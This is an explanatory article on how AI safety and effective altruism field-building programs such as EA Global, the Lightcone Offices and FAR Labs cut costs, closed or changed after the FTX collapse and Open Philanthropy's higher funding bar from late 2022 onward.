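# Cuts to AI safety field-building and community programs in 2023

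## How people entered AI safety work by late 2022, and who paid

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems through technical research and policy. Field-building is spending to bring people into a field and prepare them for it, rather than to fund the research itself. It covers courses, student groups, conferences, shared offices, training schemes and small personal grants. In 2022 much of this money came from two funders close to effective altruism (EA), the movement to do the most good with given resources. One of them, the Future Fund, collapsed that November. The other, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and EA community growth in the same month, then resumed them with a stricter standard. Over the following year some programs cut their spending, some closed, some carried on without pay,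 and others grew.

Both funders treated AI safety as part of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Their recruiting budgets covered AI, biosecurity and general EA outreach, so almost every total below includes spending on more than AI safety.

### The pipeline

The path into paid AI safety work is usually called the pipeline. Its stages are an introduction to the field, a course or group, a conference, research training, and finally a grant or a job.

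Newcomers could learn about AI safety from organizations such as 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It offered them free reading and sometimes a conversation with a full-time adviser. Open Philanthropy helped pay for those advisers, according to a 2022 update on its movement-building team's work by Claire Zabel, who led the team.

Next, people took a course or joined a student group. The ML Safety Scholars Program offered up to 100 students a nine-week summer course in machine learning, deep learning and technical topics in safety. The FTX Future Fund (2022) provided up to $490,000 for it, or about $4,900 per place.

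At the conference stage, the main example is EA Global, a series of large international meetings run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Attendees could hear talks and, probably more useful to a newcomer, meet one-to-one with people who already worked in the field. Some also received travel grants. People who wanted to stay near those contacts could look for a desk in a shared office, such as the one run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, with Future Fund support.

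Research training was more selective. MATS, then called SERI MATS, paired each trainee with an established researcher as mentor and provided a living stipend. Open Philanthropy granted about $1 million for the program in April 2022.

The last stage was funding to do the work, either as a salary or as a personal grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialized in personal grants; Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported 34 grantees and about $2.1 million for the second half of 2021. The Future Fund also made personal grants, including $37,500 to one person for AI safety research and $42,600 to another for salary and computing costs. It gave more than 20 university students $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety.

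In practice, people skipped stages or repeated one several times. Zabel also thought that good research could attract people as effectively as outreach, because one new idea opens up smaller questions for newcomers to work on and shows that progress is possible. If she was right, a count of program places understates the routes into the field, and losing a program need not mean losing everyone who would have passed through it.

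### The expansion of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy's movement-building team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. Partway through 2022 it had already passed $65 million. Zabel cautioned that a few unusually large grants drove part of the 2022 figure, and that some of the money was for regranting programs that had yet to choose their final recipients. The team had four people, and she expected that with more staff it could double its annual commitments several more times.

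The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, launched publicly in late February 2022. By its first public update in June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It labeled $34 million of that "Effective Altruism" and $20 million "Artificial Intelligence". Around $14 million went to CEA, partly for conferences and student groups. Another $2 million went to Lightcone and $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer program to high-school students.

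The FTX Future Fund was designed partly for speed. It gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and typically approved their proposals within 72 hours. Nearly half of all its grants were below $50,000, but together these totaled only about $2 million, so many people were relying on a very small share of the fund's spending.

A 2024 study by CEARCH, a small research organization within EA, covered "meta" funding across funders. This category includes recruitment and training, but also fundraising and research on which causes to support.

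| Year | EA meta funding, excluding FTX |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $109 million |
| 2022 | $193 million |
| 2023 | $117 million |

About 65 percent of the three-year total went to longtermist causes. CEARCH excluded FTX funding because of clawbacks, the bankruptcy estate's demands that recipients return money paid before the collapse, which had made the funding more like a loan than a gift. Adding back just the $34 million that the Future Fund had labeled "Effective Altruism" by June would raise the 2022 peak to roughly $227 million and the fall to 2023 from 39 percent to almost half. These estimates are rough because the categories do not match exactly. On either count, 2023 spending was still slightly above the 2021 level, but people had made plans based on the exceptional funding of 2022.

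Zabel argued that this was good value for funders because, in her experience, most longtermist projects lacked suitable people, while money was plentiful and grantmakers lacked the time to direct it. Her team's research also suggested that its grantees were recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate. She therefore put the efficient use of working time, which she called "time-effectiveness", ahead of cost-effectiveness in most cases.

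Scholarships, for example, use mostly cash, while career advising takes up the working hours of someone who could be doing something else valuable. Zabel favored programs like scholarships because they achieved more per working hour, while accepting that they generally achieved less per dollar.

The evidence for the recruitment claim was decent but limited. Most of it came from people already doing work that Open Philanthropy's advisers considered promising, who said the funded projects had helped them significantly on the way. Some named a project without being prompted, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But people who sincerely credit a course might have entered the field anyway, so their testimony can't establish how many people work in the field only because of a program, which is the number needed to judge the spending. Zabel acknowledged the uncertainty. She wanted to see early signs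 of faster growth within a year or two, and said she would become much more pessimistic about the work if none appeared.

The argument for spending money to save time also depended on money being abundant. Programs designed around it would look worse as soon as money became less plentiful.

### Two contractions

The first came with the failure of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose principals financed the Future Fund. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the resignations the next day.

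Also on 10 November, Open Philanthropy announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. It expected requests from projects that FTX had supported, its own assets had shrunk, partly because Meta stock had fallen, and the community seeking funding was growing. It kept existing commitments and still considered urgent requests, especially small ones. Around the turn of the year, it replaced the pause with a higher funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant).

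To set that bar, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one. They sorted the ranked grants into tiers and separately estimated how much the organization could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. They then chose a cutoff that gave a sustainable rate of spending with some room for growth. Open Philanthropy would fund grants at least as good as those in tier 4, and would fund tier 5 grants under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

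About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months, by dollar value, would have qualified outright, or about 70 percent counting every tier 5 grant. Open Philanthropy considered 55 percent a reasonable point estimate, but said this did not make the other 45 percent bad grants. The estimate covers AI, biosecurity and community growth together. Open Philanthropy published no separate figure for field-building, where the share could have been higher or lower.

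In some cases the staff ranked parts of a single grant separately, because the first million dollars may do far more good than the second. A program could therefore meet the bar at a smaller size but not at its old one. Open Philanthropy also said it generally tried to give organizations time to plan when it ended support, which is one reason a decision made in the winter might not affect a program until months later.

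Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years despite the higher bar, since it now had many more good proposals to choose from. But its field-building spending fell at first. CEARCH found that Open Philanthropy's grants for building capacity in work on global catastrophic risks tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fell by about a third in 2023, to twice the 2021 level. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a later tally, is too broad to show whether funding for AI safety field-building followed the same pattern.

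 It covers grantmaking across every EA cause, which appears to have declined steadily since 2022.

### Why field-building was exposed

Field-building programs can easily cut much of their spending. A conference organizer can book a cheaper venue, serve less food and fund fewer flights, and a training program can offer fewer stipends, without laying anyone off. A research group would usually have to lay off researchers to save the same share of its budget.

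This explanation needs some care, because staff are the largest cost in EA organizations generally. CEARCH estimated that these organizations spend about 58 percent of their budgets on salaries, 8 percent on other staff costs and 35 percent on everything else, so the average organization could quickly cut only about a third of its budget. Conferences, catered offices and scholarship programs probably spend a larger share on things other than staff than the average, which includes research organizations, but CEARCH did not report separate figures for them. Where a program's costs were mostly salaries, a serious cut meant losing staff or asking them to work without pay.

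The cuts were harder to argue against because the programs' effects on careers took years to appear. A 17-year-old who took an Atlas scholarship in 2022 could still have been an undergraduate in 2025. Anyone deciding in early 2023 whether to renew such a program had attendance figures and participants' opinions, but very few participants had yet started careers by which to judge it.

Applicants also had few funders to choose from. Open Philanthropy supplied about $299 million of the roughly $419 million that CEARCH counted for 2021 to 2023. It was also a major funder of EA Funds, which housed the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, so an organizer it turned down could apply to one of those smaller funds and still depend partly on its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mostly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was the main sizable alternative.

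### Telling the cases apart

Programs that ran into trouble in 2023 did not all do so in the same way, and two questions help to separate them.

A program could close, shrink, continue unpaid or grow. Continuing unpaid is a separate category because a volunteer-run program can look healthy from outside, with the same name and events, while its organizers run out of savings and patience. CEARCH noted much greater interest among funders in field-building outside EA, with AI safety as its example, so an AI safety program could grow in the same year that a general EA program shrank.

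*Was money the stated cause, one cause among several, or not a cause?* The word "stated" matters because organizers and funders may describe the same decision differently. When funders raise their bar, a refusal is also partly a judgment of merit, since the organizer runs out of money because the funder prefers to fund something else.

It can be hard to tell whether a program was cut for lack of money. In 2023, Berlin's EA group had chosen its top candidates for a paid community manager when the funding fell through, and volunteers kept running the group. A former organizer had heard that CEA withdrew the money mainly because it had made city groups a lower priority after reports of sexual harassment elsewhere in EA. CEA replied that it had never guaranteed the money and that the harassment reports had played no part. It said that funds were tighter after FTX's collapse and that a new country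 or region might make better use of them.

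## Conferences made cheaper from late 2022

The cuts began with conferences. CEA ran EA Global itself and supported EAGx, a set of smaller regional conferences organized by local teams and open to people newer to EA. Both series continued, but at a much lower cost per person. CEA reduced the cost at first by serving fewer meals and paying for less travel, and later also by finding cheaper venues and charging attendees more.

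### The notice of late 2022

In late 2022, CEA announced that it expected to spend less on events in 2023. It said that Open Philanthropy had less money and that more projects were competing for it, which were also two of the reasons for Open Philanthropy's pause. CEA didn't cite FTX's collapse as a reason, although the Future Fund had been one of its large donors. But CEA later described its original 2023 budget as a pre-FTX plan, so the collapse clearly mattered to it.

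Until late 2022, CEA had paid for people to travel to any EA conference that accepted them. It then told applicants to plan on receiving no travel grant unless it had already approved one. It also expected to stop serving three meals a day. It might stop paying EA Global "volunteers" (it had tried paying them at the previous two conferences), charge higher earners more, and cap attendance at some events instead of admitting everyone who met a certain standard. When readers asked how much travel funding would remain, a member of the events team guessed about 10 percent of the 2022 amount and warned them not to take the figure too literally.

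Some readers thought CEA could reduce the effect of the cut to travel funding by answering applicants sooner. Several Australians had applied about 90 days before the 2022 conferences and heard back only 30 to 40 days before. One reader found flights from London to San Francisco for £400 to £500 about two months ahead, compared with £1,500 or more in some cases at short notice. CEA replaced its separate applications with a single one for all three EA Globals in 2023, so that accepted applicants could book early. That probably helped people who could nearly afford the trip, but it didn't help those who needed CEA to pay for their travel. A student organizer in Turkey, for example, expected to attend the next European EAGx alone, instead of with six others from the college group, if CEA paid for no travel.

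The savings were slow to arrive. CEA (2023) explained in a post that August that it had booked the venues and much of the set-up for the February conference in the Bay Area and the May conference in London before FTX collapsed. It booked the October conference in Boston after the collapse. It checked whether that conference still made sense and decided to go ahead, though the post's author regretted not having thought harder about it.

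The 2022 EA Global in San Francisco cost $3.6 million, more than any before it. In 2023, the Bay Area conference cost $2 million and the London conference £1.95 million. Across the two years, costs ranged from roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per person. These figures exclude staff salaries, software and office space, which would add about 25 percent. CEA wanted to reduce the cost of each conference to $2 million or less, and thought it could keep a good share of the value at about 75 percent of the cost.

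### Where London's money went

| London 2023 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signage | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other | £161,317 | 8% |

Catering and venue made up 65 percent of the total, and CEA suggested treating them as one cost. Its best guess was that large venues keep their hire price low and recover the money on food, because customers fix on the first price they hear. Most large venues insist on their own caterer and set a minimum spend. In Boston that minimum was $540,000, which covered about three meals plus basic snacks and drinks. Lunch cost $55 a head, dinner $65, and a cup of tea $8. CEA could therefore save money by serving three meals instead of five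 or six, but cutting further would save very little.

Travel grants made up less than 6 percent of the London budget, so cutting them further would have saved little, but the earlier cut may have saved a substantial amount. CEA said it had cut "the majority" of its travel grants. Since £110,000 remained, that would mean a saving of at least £110,000 at a conference like London. If the 10 percent guess was right and the cut fell evenly across events, the saving would have been closer to £1 million, more than the catering bill.

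Travel grants affected who could come. CEA later put the average EA Global travel grant at $1,100. At that rate, London's grants would have covered about 125 of its roughly 1,500 attendees. Cutting meals makes the weekend slightly worse for everyone, but refusing a travel grant can keep someone away entirely, and those kept away are disproportionately students, people between jobs and people who live far from London or San Francisco. CEA pointed out that few applications came from low- and middle-income countries and that most requests for travel money came from the US, UK and Europe. That is a fair reply about where the grants had been going, but it doesn't show who gave up on applying once grants became scarce.

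### The argument about dinner

CEA dropped the Saturday and Sunday dinners at the Bay Area conference in February 2023. Attendees reported about as many new connections and booked about as many meetings as at conferences with dinner. But most people left at around 6 p.m. and did not come back, whereas with dinner many had stayed until the venue closed at 10. CEA judged that the event was a bit worse but that the saving was worthwhile.

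One reader of the original notice had argued that the catered dinners were good value. He guessed that a dinner cost about $30 and was worth as much as 20 more minutes of EA Global, which is equivalent to $90 an hour. The conference itself cost about $2,000 per person for around 20 hours of useful contact, or $100 an hour. He had started from $4,000 per person, which favored the dinners even more. On those numbers, a funder who thinks EA Global is worth paying for should keep the dinners.

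CEA replied that big venues charge far more for a meal than restaurants. At Boston's $65 a meal, the same method gives $195 an hour, almost twice the rate for the conference as a whole. At the Oakland Marriott, where dinner averaged about $80, it gives $240 an hour. CEA's explanation persuaded at least one critic, who had assumed the events team was making a mistake but came to think the market was odd.

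The estimate that dinner is worth twenty minutes of conference time is the weak point. At $65, dinner is as cost-effective as the rest of the conference if it's worth about 40 minutes, and people were leaving up to four hours early. Some of them presumably ate together at the many restaurants near the Oakland venue, and readers mentioned that attendees had organized outside dinners even when CEA provided food. The number of connections attendees reported stayed steady, which suggests that the lost evenings mattered little, but this evidence is thin because it is self-reported and the conferences differed in other ways too.

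### Cheaper kinds of event

Some readers wanted CEA to reconsider the format of its conferences as well as the food. One suggested that $2,000 could hire a London pub for 100 people for an evening, which would cost 1 percent as much per head as EA Global and surely provide more than 1 percent of the benefit. Another replied that an evening allows about a tenth as much time for meetings, and that a smaller crowd gives attendees less choice of whom to meet. CEA added that speakers will travel to address hundreds of people but not a single roomful.

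Online conferences cost far less than in-person ones and, by CEA's figures, produced about half as many connections per person. A member of the events team conceded that if CEA cared only about connections per dollar, it might run only online events. He thought people were much less likely to make a big career change, such as leaving a PhD, after an online event. That is plausible, but when another reader asked how EA Global compared with 80,000 Hours on career changes per dollar, he said CEA had no such measure. It tracked attendance, connections and how valuable people found the event. CEA could therefore check whether attendees noticed a cut much more easily than whether fewer of them changed jobs.

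It also considered smaller conferences and cheaper locations, but neither seemed to lower the cost per person enough. Organizers also worried that well-connected people wouldn't travel to a city with few EA organizations. Several experienced attendees agreed that a long journey would be reason enough to skip a conference where they mostly did unpaid mentoring.

### CEA's whole budget

CEA budgeted $31.4 million for 2023, including $15.4 million for events, according to its fundraising post from late that year. The events budget included $9.5 million for EA Global and $3.0 million for EAGx. Actual spending was running about 20 percent below budget. In reply to a critic, CEA (2023) said spending had fallen by between $4.8 million and $5.8 million from 2022.

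| Year | CEA's total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9M | Reported spending |
| 2022 | About $30M–$31M | Worked back from 2023 |
| 2023 | About $25M | Budget less 20 percent |
| 2024 | About $20.4M | Worked back from 2025 |
| 2025 | $20.5M | Reported, excluding EA Funds and an Oxford office |

Even after the cuts, CEA was spending more than three times as much in 2023 as in 2021. However, 2021 is a poor baseline because CEA held one in-person EA Global and no in-person EAGx conferences that year, compared with three and nine in 2023.

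For 2024 and 2025, CEA reported "operational costs", which may not cover everything in the 2023 budget, such as its grants to local groups. Some of the apparent fall after 2023 could reflect this change in definition. The 2025 total was $21.8 million, but this included EA Funds' running costs and Trajan House, the Oxford office, which CEA took over that summer. Without them, spending was only 0.4 percent higher than in 2024.

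CEA had 37 core staff after the 2023 cuts, the same number as at the end of 2022. It had 29 at the end of 2021, or 24 without an operations team that later moved to Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. Staff costs made up about 20 percent of CEA's spending in 2023, far below the average for EA organizations, so it could save millions without layoffs. CEA also had an interim leader for much of the year and was trying to avoid changes that a new chief executive couldn't easily reverse.

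The critic thought this was backwards. He suspected that CEA was keeping weaker projects from the years when funding was plentiful while asking the public for money to save its better ones, and he wanted it to cut staff. His main target was the online team, which ran the EA Forum and had a budget of about $2 million. CEA replied that it had reduced its spending and did not plan to replace several people who had left that team. This shows that CEA had made real cuts, but not whether they were the right ones.

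CEA expected a budget of at least $28.2 million for 2024. If Open Philanthropy paid 80 percent, which it had not yet agreed to do, and other established donors gave about $2 million, CEA would still need to raise $3.6 million. CEA said it could usefully spend another $295,000 a year on conference travel, enough for about 270 average-sized grants for attending EA Global. It assured donors that none of their money would go toward Effective Ventures' settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate. CEA's reported spending for 2024 was far below $28.2 million, though the two figures may be based on different definitions.

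CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that CEA grew from 42 core staff at the end of 2024 to 66 at the end of 2025. Thirteen of the new staff transferred from Effective Ventures' operations team and EA Funds. Lower non-staff spending offset the larger payroll.

### Attendance and prices since 2022

The three EA Globals of 2022 drew about 1,300 to 1,500 people each. CEA's *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* predicted that attendance would drop to perhaps 1,000 per event because of the travel cuts, but London still drew about 1,500. CEA's later cost and revenue figures imply around 3,000 attendees in 2023, at least a fifth fewer than in 2022, though this is a rough calculation from rounded numbers. The 2024 total was 2,870.

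The bigger savings came in that second year, once CEA could renegotiate or move. In December 2024 CEA reported these changes:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, cost per attendee | ~$2,000 | ~$1,600 |
| EA Global, after attendees' payments | ~$1,900 | ~$1,300 |
| Share of EA Global's costs that attendees paid | 4.7% | 16% |
| EAGx, cost per attendee after payments | ~$845 | ~$580 |

Every EA Global in 2024 cost less than $1.5 million, well under the target. CEA cut London's venue and catering bill from $1.7 million to $800,000, with about 100 fewer attendees. In Boston, it used the same venue again but saved more than $260,000 on food and drink, plus about $55,000 on audiovisual services by removing a stage. Only a couple of people complained in the survey that there were too few talks.

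CEA also hired a full-time production associate to do work it had previously paid a production company to do. If the new cost figures leave out salaries, as the 2023 ones did, a little of that saving is just spending that moved into uncounted salaries.

EA Global's organizers also raised the default ticket price, from £200, or about $200, in 2023 to £400 or $500 in 2024. The new price was close to that of 2021, with discounts for students, people on low incomes and some mentors. One reader worried that $500 would put off newcomers who could not yet tell whether the conference was worth it. CEA expected to grant nearly all requests for free tickets from people in financial hardship, but warned that it might have to change this policy if it received too many. Attendees' payments rose from $282,000 in 2023 to $675,000 in 2024. Some people in the intended audience still stayed away because they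 thought their place would cost CEA more than they would gain, and by the end of 2024 CEA was telling them to apply and leave that judgment to its staff.

Attendance then recovered, with the number of different people attending an EA Global rising from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, according to CEA. (The 2,870 above counts people once for each conference they attended.) EA Global (2025) reported that London in 2025 had 1,596 attendees, the most at any EA Global, at a net cost of about $850 each. Its organizers had also become better at directing travel money. People used about 98 percent of the support approved for London, whereas a quarter or more had gone unused in the past.

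CEA said it had grown without lowering its admissions bar. But it had adjusted that bar in late 2024 to admit people with scarce skills who hadn't yet engaged deeply with EA, so some of the growth may have come from people it would previously have turned down.

Attendees' ratings held up reasonably well through these changes. When asked how likely they were to recommend the conference on a ten-point scale, attendees gave an average of 9.02 in 2022 and about 8.8 in 2024, which was higher than in 2023. The 2025 London conference scored 9.07, the highest yet. These scores include only attendees who chose to answer the survey, so they leave out anyone who stayed home for lack of a travel grant.

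EAGx kept growing in number, from nine events in 2022 to ten in 2023 and eleven in 2024. Different people attending rose from 2,866 in 2024 to 3,238 in 2025, and CEA expanded a newer series of one-day "EA Summits" from three to nine. Local organizers found savings of their own:

- The Dutch conference fell from €586 per attendee in 2024 to €387 in 2025, when it had 517 attendees, according to Herbert, in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*.
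- EAGxAustralasia's organizers brought their cost down from $452 to $382 over three conferences, excluding travel support.
- The Latin American conference became a Mexico City one, partly to make better use of travel money. EAGxCDMX (2025) had 182 attendees.

CEA planned three EA Globals for 2026. San Francisco took place in February and London in May, and an East Coast conference was due in October or November. In October, CEA's events page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, listed no further EA Global before San Francisco in March 2027. The default ticket was still $500, with free places for some students and job seekers, and CEA still could not fund every travel request.

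### How much of this was AI safety

EA Global serves people who work on global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI, so only part of its budget went to AI safety field-building, and that share is hard to estimate. The organizers described their Bay Area audience as historically focused on global catastrophic risks (such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war), and on AI safety in particular. For London in 2024, they expected most attendees to be focused on AI and other catastrophic risks, with about half of the program on those subjects. AI safety was probably the largest single interest at both conferences and a clear majority interest only in the Bay Area.

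In February 2024 CEA made this explicit by restricting the content of the Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks. It did so partly because most of its money came from funders who prioritized those risks, notably the Open Philanthropy team responsible for building capacity in that area, and they liked the idea of a specialized event. The events team was also keen, and people from other fields had found earlier Bay Area conferences less useful because so few of their colleagues came.

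One organizer of EA groups objected that CEA should be building a broad movement and leaving specialized conferences to others. An animal advocate wanted CEA to split up EA Global, which he saw as three or four barely related conferences in one building. CEA was more interested in a dedicated AI safety conference, which it thought would attract people who would never come to an EA Global. But its staff weren't AI experts and would have needed a partner organization to lead it.

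CEA dropped the restriction for 2025. It had decided to build its community around EA's general principles. A large majority of the 2024 attendees said they would have come to an ordinary EA Global anyway, so the label had apparently done little to change who attended. The 2024 event also cost about $1,900 per attendee, compared with an average of $1,600 that year.

The conference helped some people move toward AI safety work. One attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied, and became a fellow. Another talked to people at several organizations, applied for jobs, and eventually received an offer to be chief operating officer of a small AI safety field-building group. CEA chose these stories from follow-up surveys that only 5 to 10 percent of attendees answer, so they don't show how often this happens. Attendees still had a mix of interests at the London conference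 in May 2026, where MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies the economics of computing and AI, met people from the World Bank as well as from Epoch and the UK's AI safety institute.

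## Shared offices and retreats from January 2023

CEA made its conferences cheaper but kept running them. Lightcone closed its shared office in Berkeley, California, and the people who closed it said they had come to doubt whether it did any good. A much cheaper residence in Blackpool, England, nearly ran out of money at the end of 2023.

### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), the wider EA community, and rationalists, a community that formed around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. It rented rooms from WeWork, which offers furnished offices on short terms, to find out quickly whether anyone would use them. The space was running within three weeks.

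On 26 January 2023, Ben Pace told users that the Lightcone Offices would close by the end of March. He ran them with Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, and the two later published their internal messages about the decision as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). The offices' last day was 24 March.

FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, and independent researchers and MATS trainees also used the space. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each, and judged that two months was enough time for them to make new plans. He also offered to put people in touch with WeWork if they wanted to keep their rooms and pay the $1,000 to $6,000 a month themselves. Lightcone was also giving up the "Lighthouses", where visitors to Berkeley could stay for up to three weeks.

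Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, including 200 to 300 who were guests, partygoers, or people who came at times the keycard data didn't cover. Lightcone's team later said that a little over 100 people had more or less permanent access.

### What the offices cost

Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000, for a subtotal of about $110,000. The organizers guessed that Lightcone's own staff time cost another $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. The rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone spent a year working out where to move and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. A longer lease would have saved roughly $23,000 a month.

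One commenter put the cost higher, at $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, and others repeated the figure. The commenter had mistakenly added the yearly $75,000 for staff to the monthly costs. The organizers are unlikely to have mistyped the staff figure, since Lightcone's payroll for the following year averaged about $178,000 per person and Lightcone said the offices took up half of one core employee's time.

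By coincidence, Lightcone cited almost the same total, $2.25 million, while fundraising in June 2023. But that figure covered the Lighthouses as well as the offices, and it may have included a second floor that Lightcone had added for a group of MATS trainees and later gave up.

The error affected an argument about whether the money was well spent. One critic claimed that $185,000 a month could house, feed and pay 50 people in Europe to work on AI risk. At his own rate of $3,700 per person, the correct figure would have paid for 31. His comparison still favored Europe by about three to one, because he assumed that the office had 30 full-time workers who would each lose a third of their productivity without it, the equivalent of losing 10 workers. Pace doubted that the 50 would produce much. In his experience, people will take free money and try to please whoever gave it, but it is far more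 difficult to get them to do specific, hard things.

### The argument that the community did harm

Habryka had thought of the offices as a way to speed up a community that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If the community was not on track, helping it indiscriminately could make things worse. He had started to think so before FTX collapsed, and wrote down most of his reasons in October 2022.

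His main worry was that people concerned about AI risk had helped bring dangerous AI closer. He thought they had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that hearing about the risks had made people more eager to race than to slow down. He also blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method had come partly out of safety research, and he guessed that it had attracted a lot of investment by removing an obstacle to selling AI products. It could also make a badly aligned system look well behaved, which would lead people to take the problem less seriously.

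He thought much alignment research looked suspiciously like work on making AI more capable, and that many researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". Several people he had once considered promising now wanted to stay away from Berkeley because they found it hard to think clearly there. He thought the offices had made this worse by making a social hierarchy more rigid, and he regretted giving in to pressure to exclude people who were interesting but awkward.

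The FTX fraud was another reason, because Habryka saw it as fairly typical of the community's attitude to honesty and only somewhat unusual in scale. He said he might be biased, and that some of his reaction might just be the alienation people feel when a social circle becomes more professional.

Pace shared many of these doubts but put more weight on the offices themselves. He thought an office was hard to experiment with because running one mostly commits the organizer to providing desks and staying out of the way. Few new collaborations had begun there between people who didn't already know each other well. To him, newcomers seemed increasingly interested in careers and networking. One office user he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out how to get rewarded.

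Commenters challenged several steps of the argument. One guessed that only 10 to 20 percent of the field was trying to make alignment look respectable. Habryka would have put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. A member of DeepMind's safety team called this "pretty wild" and listed research on oversight, deception and other technical problems. Habryka gave only about a 3 percent chance that people close to the rationalists had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade.

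Another commenter asked what most of this had to do with the offices, since many items on Habryka's list, such as the danger of training models on the internet, had no obvious connection to them. The commenter argued that a community can do harm overall while some of its projects do good, and that an office where people commonly regarded faster AI progress as bad seemed unlikely to produce another AI company. Pace answered that an able, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain good standing in EA, get into the offices, and recruit talented people who thought they would be doing good. He believed he would have let Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, work there if the offices had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked.

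Pace's scenario is possible, but it is an argument for choosing members more carefully. When a reader suggested this, Pace said that Lightcone had been trying to serve the EA community and couldn't decide on its own who belonged to it. So the organizers' case is much stronger against an office that admits people largely on their standing in EA than against shared offices in general. They also had more evidence about the downsides than the benefits. Pace learned in his interviews of good effects he hadn't known about, which left him more hopeful about building something similar later.

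A former MATS trainee described one of those benefits in the comments, saying that being at the offices over a summer had made them learn alignment more than three times as fast as in a place where nobody else worked on it. They were also in a training program at the time, so the offices can't account for all of the difference.

### Whether money played a part

Pace said cost had little to do with the decision and he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He said he had mainly wanted to move on to something better, whereas Habryka wanted to ask whether they were helping at all.

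Money may have played a part. Lightcone received $9.5 million in grants in 2022, including $4 million from the Future Fund, and it made large cuts after FTX collapsed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $2.96 million over two years, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*. Most of that was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy gave no reason, so it may have been withdrawing from that work anyway or responding to Lightcone's own decision to stop.

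The organizers' account is still more convincing. Habryka's list predates FTX's collapse, and Lightcone was keeping a far more expensive building, a run-down hotel nearby called the Rose Garden Inn, where it had originally planned to move the offices. Pace's belief that the offices weren't competing with other projects for money is harder to accept. He said the major funders had too few things to spend on, but by then one of them had collapsed and Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding.

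### FAR Labs

One commenter wondered what the closure would achieve, since the organizations in the offices had apparently raised money from the same funders for another office within weeks. The fundraising claim seems to be right. FAR.AI opened FAR Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $280,000 from Open Philanthropy for the office, with support starting that same month.

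By December, FAR Labs housed FAR.AI, AI Impacts and MATS, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), though neither FAR.AI nor its funders described it as a replacement for the Lightcone Offices. FAR Labs had about 40 members, so many of Lightcone's 100 or so regulars must have gone elsewhere or worked from home.

FAR Labs also charged its members. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* (2023) explained that dues paid for daily operations, which broke even or made a slight loss, while grants would pay for programs, workshops and visitors. FAR Labs prioritized organizations over individuals. Open Philanthropy (2024) later granted it another $1.7 million over three years. Spread over 40 members, that is about $14,000 each per year, roughly what Lightcone had spent per regular user. Some of the grant probably paid for visitors and events, so the comparison is imprecise, but it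 suggests that dues didn't make the office cheap for funders. FAR Labs was still taking new members and short-term visitors in 2025.

### Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings that it rents out for events. Jaan Tallinn lent Lightcone about $20 million for the purchase and part of the renovation. In early 2025 a reader asked how Lightcone could seek money for Lighthaven when the campus looked like a more luxurious version of the offices Lightcone had closed as possibly harmful.

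Lightcone's team replied that Lighthaven differed from the offices in who used it and who paid. Only 10 to 20 people, including the team, worked at Lighthaven permanently. Most users came for a conference or a program, and many came from outside EA. The team also charged for most things, which it thought made its relations with users less sycophantic. It said it had never given up on bringing people together in person, only on the community that the offices served. In his closing messages, Pace had asked for something like Lighthaven, imagining an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats with perhaps a small office attached.

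The reply is fairly persuasive about selection, which was the weakest point of the old offices. It is less persuasive about Habryka's fear of speeding up AI, because Lighthaven has continued to host AI safety programs, including MATS. Lightcone would presumably say that it now chooses which programs to support.

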